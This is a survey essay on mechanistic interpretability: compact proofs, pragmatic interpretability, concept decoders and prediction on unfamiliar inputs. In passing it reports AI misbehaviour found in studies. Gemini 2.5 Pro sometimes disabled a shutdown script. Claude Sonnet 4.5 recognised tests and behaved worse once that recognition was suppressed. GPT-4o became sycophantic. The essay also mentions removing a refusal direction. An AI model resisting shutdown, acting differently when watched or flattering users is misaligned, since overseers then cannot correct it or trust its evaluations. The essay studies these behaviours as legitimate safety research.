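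In Smith's example of colours and shapes, ordinary training favours a feature for each combination, because then only one feature is active per object. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, naming one of the 10,000 combinations takes log₂ 10,000, or about 13.3 bits, the same as naming a colour and a shape separately. But the dictionary of combinations has to describe 10,000 directions, compared with 200 for the separate features, so the separate features give a shorter total description when we count the dictionary too. In Ayonrinde and Pearce's experiment with handwritten digits, features for sizeable line segments gave shorter descriptions than features for either memorised digits or tiny fragments.

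The main objection to choosing the shortest explanation is that it may not be easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is shorter than the original but doesn't seem any easier to understand. Ayonrinde and Pearce therefore also require that people be able to understand each feature separately. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest a related requirement, that people be able to look up part of an explanation without decoding all of it. These requirements rule out the zip file, but they make the choice depend on more than length. Length also depends on what the reader already knows, since "French" is a short label only for someone who has the concept.

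### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, measure an explanation by how much it helps to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some number. An explanation is better if it allows a shorter proof or a guaranteed minimum closer to the true accuracy. To be valid, the proof must assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out.

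Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The models attend more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copy the number they attend to most. The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs. This amounts to writing out the full trace for each input, which takes roughly 8 million operations per input.

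A shorter proof uses the fact that the model's output is built from a weighted average of contributions from the four numbers. If the model is right on certain simpler lists, with at most three different numbers, it must be right on the original list, so only a few hundred thousand cases need checking. The shortest proofs also rely on how attention increases with a number's size. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

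| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Check only the simpler lists | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| The same, with cruder estimates of the errors | 2²¹ | 0.349 |

Checking the simpler lists makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shortest proofs lower it much more because they treat attention as depending only on size, which is only approximately true. Among proofs that relied on this approximation, the guarantee tended to be better for models that fitted it more closely, so the method tends to give better guarantees for explanations closer to what the model does.

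Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare the accounts of group multiplication. Their program builds an ideal network that follows the proposed explanation exactly, then calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones. If the ideal network puts the right answer 10 points ahead and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network must be right. If they could reduce it by 12, the proof doesn't establish that the real network is right on that input.

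With Wu and colleagues' own explanation, symmetry lets a single run check the ideal network. The proof based on this explanation took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the 100 networks. The average guarantee was 91.7 per cent for the networks that fitted the explanation and 50.4 per cent for all 100. The proof based on cosets did not guarantee any accuracy for any network.

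This favours Wu and colleagues' account, but they regard a poor guarantee as weak evidence against an explanation. Somebody has to turn an informal account into a proof, and a more skilful proof might give a better guarantee. A proof can also be short for reasons other than insight into the network. For example, a faster way of multiplying matrices would shorten many proofs without explaining anything about the model.

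Compact proofs are also hard to apply to large models, because small errors can add up. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of a model's matrices separately, the worst possible combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual one, and the guarantee became useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors mostly cancel out.

### Detail, purpose and uniqueness

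None of the proofs in the table is best for every purpose. Someone who needs a guarantee of 95 per cent must use the longer proof, while someone who wants to know roughly how the model works may prefer the explanation behind the shorter one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make this point by quoting the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob, who holds that we can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". Proving that a critical system is safe may take a very detailed explanation, but a rougher one may be enough to monitor or steer a model.

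*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) questions the assumption that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists describe an organism at several levels, none of which is the only correct one. Similarly, an explanation in terms of attention heads and another in terms of features could both be right about the same model. But this doesn't remove the conflicts that Méloux and colleagues found, because the explanations they compared were of the same kind and had the same purpose, yet still differed on which steps the network takes or where it takes them.

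Ayonrinde and Jaburi still hold that each network has a single ideal explanation, given by the structures it has learned. They again rely on the "no miracles" argument, which is least convincing when thousands of incompatible explanations succeed equally well.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether researchers need a unique explanation. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. For researchers who do want a unique explanation, Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any part out.

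How much the choice matters depends on the researcher's goal. In the network with two copies of the input, a circuit containing only A is enough to predict the output. But a researcher who relied on that circuit to switch the behaviour off would remove A and find the behaviour unchanged.

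## The case for treating prediction as enough

Some researchers now judge interpretability mainly by its results on measurable tasks, including prediction. They argue that only predictions can show whether an explanation is right, that many uses need only a reliable detector, and that nobody may ever be able to explain a large model completely. They don't claim that every prediction is an explanation.

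### Checking claims of understanding

A satisfying explanation can be wrong even when interventions seem to confirm it, as happened with the coset account of the card network. The only way to guard against such mistakes is to work out what an explanation implies about untested cases and then test them.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) describes a more extreme view, that AI is a branch of engineering and concrete results matter more than understanding. Potts disagrees, and compares this to structural engineers claiming not to need models of wind shear. But he concedes that when OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, and the developers fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knows, nobody used a circuit. If his livelihood depended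 on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely for now on large teams trying to provoke bad behaviour, and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail.

A probe that detects dangerous requests is useful if it is usually right, even if nobody knows why. This is a good argument as long as the requests resemble the ones used to test the probe, but its accuracy can fall sharply when they don't.

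### Google DeepMind's pragmatic approach

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. The team now starts from a long-term safety goal and chooses a proxy task, something measurable on today's models that should track progress towards the goal. For example, if the goal is to find hidden aims in future AI systems, one group of researchers can train a hidden aim into a model and see whether a second group can find it.

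The team's main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved badly in 0 per cent of the company's alignment tests, but it had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers derived a direction for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of bad behaviour rose to about 8 per cent. The method worked even though the researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who heads the DeepMind team, uses the same example to argue that simple steering can beat more complex methods.

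However, they did need to know whether subtracting the direction had uncovered the bad behaviour or caused it. It could have caused it if the direction also encoded something related to misbehaviour. DeepMind's team mentions this possibility but doubts that it happened here. Either mechanism would produce the same 8 per cent, so only further experiments could tell them apart.

The team says that near-complete reverse-engineering still feels "far out of reach", for several reasons. Features are in superposition, sometimes across several layers. Sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Backup components hide the effects of interventions. Models also increasingly act as agents that use tools over many steps, and each randomly chosen word affects what comes next. The team suspects that networks have some clear structure that accounts for the main patterns in their behaviour,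 and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that researchers have hardly begun to understand.

These are claims about priorities. The team describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and doesn't ask others to stop. But it does want to judge that work by its results on tasks, because of its own experience with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 on them, largely trying to reconstruct activations more accurately with few active features, and learned little about whether the features were useful. It learned more from testing whether classifiers built on a few sparse autoencoder features would cope better with new kinds of data than ordinary probes. The team had expected that they would, but by and large they didn't.

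Sometimes the team explains behaviour without looking inside the model. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro learned while solving maths problems that it would be shut down before finishing, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was treating two instructions as conflicting. When they added to the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. On Woodward's account this counts as an explanation, because it shows how the behaviour depends on the prompt. It doesn't show how the model weighs one instruction against another.

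The team also warns that a method can succeed on a proxy without achieving the actual goal. A lie detector that only catches explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could get a perfect score on a test but miss strategic deception. The critical post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* predicts that the whole programme will fail in this way, because researchers who keep only the methods that score best on a metric will stop producing understanding. A reader of the team's post added that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. The team accepts that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thinks too many already do.

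### Training one model to predict another

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, an essay responding to the DeepMind team, argues that pragmatic work pays too little attention to compositional structure and that full reverse-engineering is indirect and may be impossible. It proposes training AI assistants on tasks that should require knowledge of a network's internal structure, such as predicting the results of interventions or finding the neurons that switch a behaviour off. Researchers would then design the assistant so that people can extract what it has learned.

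The essay's example is a system that Huang, Choi and colleagues built for Llama 3.1 8B in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025). An encoder turns each activation into a list of at most 16 concepts from a set of 32,768. A decoder, a modified copy of Llama, receives the lists and a question about the model's behaviour, and has to answer without access to the original activations. The encoder never receives the question, so it can't tailor its lists to the answer.

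Training starts with passages from the web, each cut into three pieces of 16 words or word fragments. Llama processes the first two pieces, the encoder takes the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third. The researchers then trained the decoder on questions about how Llama represented its users, including their marital status. They trained on 78 characteristics and tested on two others, gender and age. On these two, the decoder eventually did about as well as a similar system with access to the full activations, so the short lists left out little that mattered, at least for these questions.

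In one case the system's answer differed from Llama's own. Llama usually mentions the user's safety when it refuses a harmful request, but the decoder mentioned legal liability, and concepts labelled with liability were active. Huang, Choi and colleagues suggest that liability influenced the refusal. Testing this would require removing those concepts and checking whether Llama still refused.

The way they trained the system raises a further doubt, because the decoder's target was the real continuation of each passage, not the one Llama would have produced. (Matching Llama's own predictions gave slightly worse results.) A decoder could therefore do well by working out what the passage was about and guessing how it went on. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls this problem text inversion. It affects any system that answers questions about activations, including the oracles in *Activation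 Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025). In one demonstration from that paper, a model has learned to give hints about a secret word, "tree", without saying it, and an oracle names the word from the model's activations. But an oracle that could reconstruct the hints might guess the word from them, as a person would, and its success would then reveal little about the model beyond the text it had read.

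Better prediction did not always make the concepts easier to understand. The decoder's predictions improved steadily throughout training, but the scores for its concepts' labels began to level off after about 100 million tokens. Sparse autoencoders with 50 active features, trained on the same text, overtook the decoder on these scores.

### Models trained to describe their own computations

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained models to predict the results of interpretability experiments. They ran the experiments on a target model, then trained an explainer, often a copy of the target, to state the results in words. The target itself stayed fixed. The explainer had three tasks:

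- **Describing features:** say what kind of text activates a given feature.
- **Predicting patches:** given "Paris is the capital of" and an activation from "Rome is the capital of", say whether patching would change the target's answer, and to what.
- **Predicting the effect of a hint:** given a multiple-choice question that ends with "Hint: B", say whether the target's answer would change without the hint, and to what.

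The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers on the last two tasks, with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B as the target.

| Explainer | Patching (%) | Removing a hint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, trained | 64.0 | 83.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3 8B, untrained | 5.0 | 8.9 |

Hints changed the target's answer on about half of the questions, but the untrained model predicted a change on only 8.6 per cent. Its descriptions of its own behaviour were therefore of little use before training, which improved them greatly.

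Li, Guo and colleagues conclude that models have privileged access to their own workings, because Qwen predicted Qwen better than Llama did. But the results for features suggest that similarity between the two models matters more than whether they are the same model. With Llama 3.1 8B as the target, a copy of that model scored 76.2 out of 100 for matching existing labels, and the older Llama 3 8B scored 77.0. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B scored only 63.9, but this rose to 74.1 when the researchers trained a map between the two models' activations. Reusing the label of the most similar training feature scored 58.5.

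The patching task is a harder test than labelling features, because the explainer has to predict the effect of a change inside the model. But a correct answer such as "it would change to Italy" doesn't include the steps by which the target gets from Rome to Italy. The explainer may have learned something about those steps, but researchers would have to interpret the explainer's own weights to find it. Li, Guo and colleagues regard such descriptions as a fast supplement to direct experiments, which should still confirm them when the stakes are high.

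### Prediction on unfamiliar inputs

If a predictor relies on something that merely accompanies a behaviour, it should fail when one occurs without the other. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* by predicting whether Llama 3 8B would answer questions correctly. They used five tasks and changed the inputs in ways that should not affect the right method, such as adding typing errors or putting prices in lira instead of dollars.

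Their most successful method, counterfactual simulation, starts from an algorithm researchers have already located in the model. For the price task, the algorithm checks whether a price is above a lower limit and below an upper one. Suppose the model gets a new question in lira. The researchers take the activation that should encode one of these checks and patch it into several dollar questions that the model answers correctly. If the model then gives the answers the algorithm implies, it probably did the check correctly for the lira question, so the researchers predict that its answer to that question is right.

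They compared this method with a probe trained to predict correctness from the activation at the prompt's last word, and with the model's own confidence in its answer. Each score below is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. For methods with several versions, the table gives the best score.

| Task and change | Probe before change | Probe after | Confidence after | Simulation after |
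|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging prices, new currency | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Choosing a name, names from another language | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Recalling facts, different worked examples | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Exam questions, distracting text added | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Following an instruction, reworded prompt | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The probe was excellent on familiar price questions, and its collapse could not have been predicted from its score on them. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten changed settings and beat earlier methods by 13.84 per cent on average.

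Part of this advantage may come from the method rather than the choice of features, because counterfactual simulation runs the model many times and a probe uses only one activation. A fairer comparison uses the same kind of probe on different activations. When the names came from another language, a probe on the causal variable scored 0.81, against 0.61 at the last word and 0.54 on the rest of the activation. But when the researchers rephrased the sentences, the probe on the rest of the activation did better than the one on the causal variable, at 0.75 against 0.67. On exam questions and instructions, where researchers know only part of the mechanism, a probe on the causal variable did no better than one at the last word.

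Knowledge of a mechanism therefore helps most when it is fairly complete. Some activations in early layers strongly affected the answer when researchers intervened on them, but were poor guides to whether it would be correct, probably because the model computes those values properly even when it goes wrong later. Huang, Tao and colleagues suggest that if two candidates for a causal variable do equally well under interventions, researchers should prefer the one that better predicts the model's mistakes.

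### Models that behave alike

In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) object to judging models only by their outputs, because two models can get identical scores even if one uses a sound method and the other uses shortcuts that will fail in new situations. They want researchers to evaluate the mechanism as well, using claims about it that an experiment could refute, that hold up when experiments are repeated, and that predict something new.

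In their example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". Spanish requires a gender, and the model uses the masculine. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor, and that researchers find a neuron that makes the model output "el". The neuron may detect doctors, in which case the model is inferring gender from a profession, or it may detect men, in which case it is only matching the article to the person's gender. Both descriptions predict the neuron's activity perfectly throughout the training data. Telling them apart requires a sentence about a female doctor or a man with another job.

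Researchers can't assume that a model uses a shortcut just because one is available. In some well-known datasets for judging whether one sentence follows from another, a model can often find the answer from one of the sentences alone, but a model trained on both may still use both.

A defender of prediction can accept all of this, because the two descriptions of the neuron make different predictions about female doctors. The example therefore counts only against testing predictions on familiar inputs. Lee and colleagues seem to agree, since they call prediction in the scientific sense the strongest form of evaluation. They mean deriving a testable claim from a hypothesis about the mechanism, not a classifier's "prediction" of a label.

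This reply is harder to give when two systems agree on every possible input, like the adding machine that looks up its sums and the one that carries digits. Such systems differ only in how they respond to damage, changes to their internal states or, if they can learn, further training.

### Reasons and calculations

Chalmers separates prediction from explanation differently. He allows that one could in principle predict everything an AI system does from its algorithm, without mentioning what the system represents or aims at, and that such an account will often predict better than any other. But the account may be too complicated for people to follow, may miss generalisations, and won't explain why the system acted as it did.

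Chalmers gives the example of a chess program whose log records that it has the goal of winning, assigns a probability of 0.8 to winning if it moves its queen to f8, and makes that move. A full trace of the program's arithmetic would predict the move more reliably, but the log gives a reason for the move and suggests what the program would have done if another move had looked better. Chalmers uses "goal" in a thin sense that applies even to a thermostat, so the explanation doesn't depend on whether the program has a mind.

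The log is partly a way to predict many positions at once with less effort, but if accuracy were the only standard, we would have to discard it as soon as we had the trace. Chalmers calls himself an "explanatory pluralist", meaning he thinks one event usually has several good explanations. The trace and the log can both be right, and which is better depends on what we want to know. His pluralism doesn't make every convenient explanation acceptable, though. He notes that models' written reasoning often misdescribes why they gave an answer, so someone still has to check that the goals and probabilities in a log correspond to something in the system.

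### When predictions include interventions

Much of the dispute disappears if predicting a model's behaviour includes predicting what it will do when someone changes its activations. The DeepMind team explicitly accepts such predictions as proxy tasks. For example, researchers claimed that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests. If they are right, removing that direction will make the model comply. The team cites this as the kind of test it wants, and Woodward would ask for the same evidence.

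The team and its critics may still disagree about which effects to measure. The team prefers predictions about behaviour to claims that a feature is "causally meaningful". One such prediction is that adding a certain vector will make a model attempt blackmail more often. Relying on these predictions helps prevent researchers from grading their own concepts. But some mistakes show up only in the intermediate values, such as overlooking the extra 1 that an adding network adds and later subtracts. A pragmatic researcher could test predictions of those values too, but would have a reason to do so only if the mistake might matter for some task.

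Predicting a wider range of results also doesn't remove the need for simplicity, because the model's own weights already predict the result of every intervention. A table of results would soon become unmanageable. With 32 layers and a ten-word prompt, there are 320 places to patch one activation and 51,040 ways to choose two of them. An assistant that predicted untested combinations must have found some regularities, but people would learn them only if the assistant could express them.

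*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests replacing the list of concepts between encoder and decoder with structured objects, such as logical formulas. For example, a formula could record that the dog bit the man and not the reverse. Researchers could then swap the roles in the formula, make the corresponding change to the model's activations, and check whether the model now answers that the man bit the dog.
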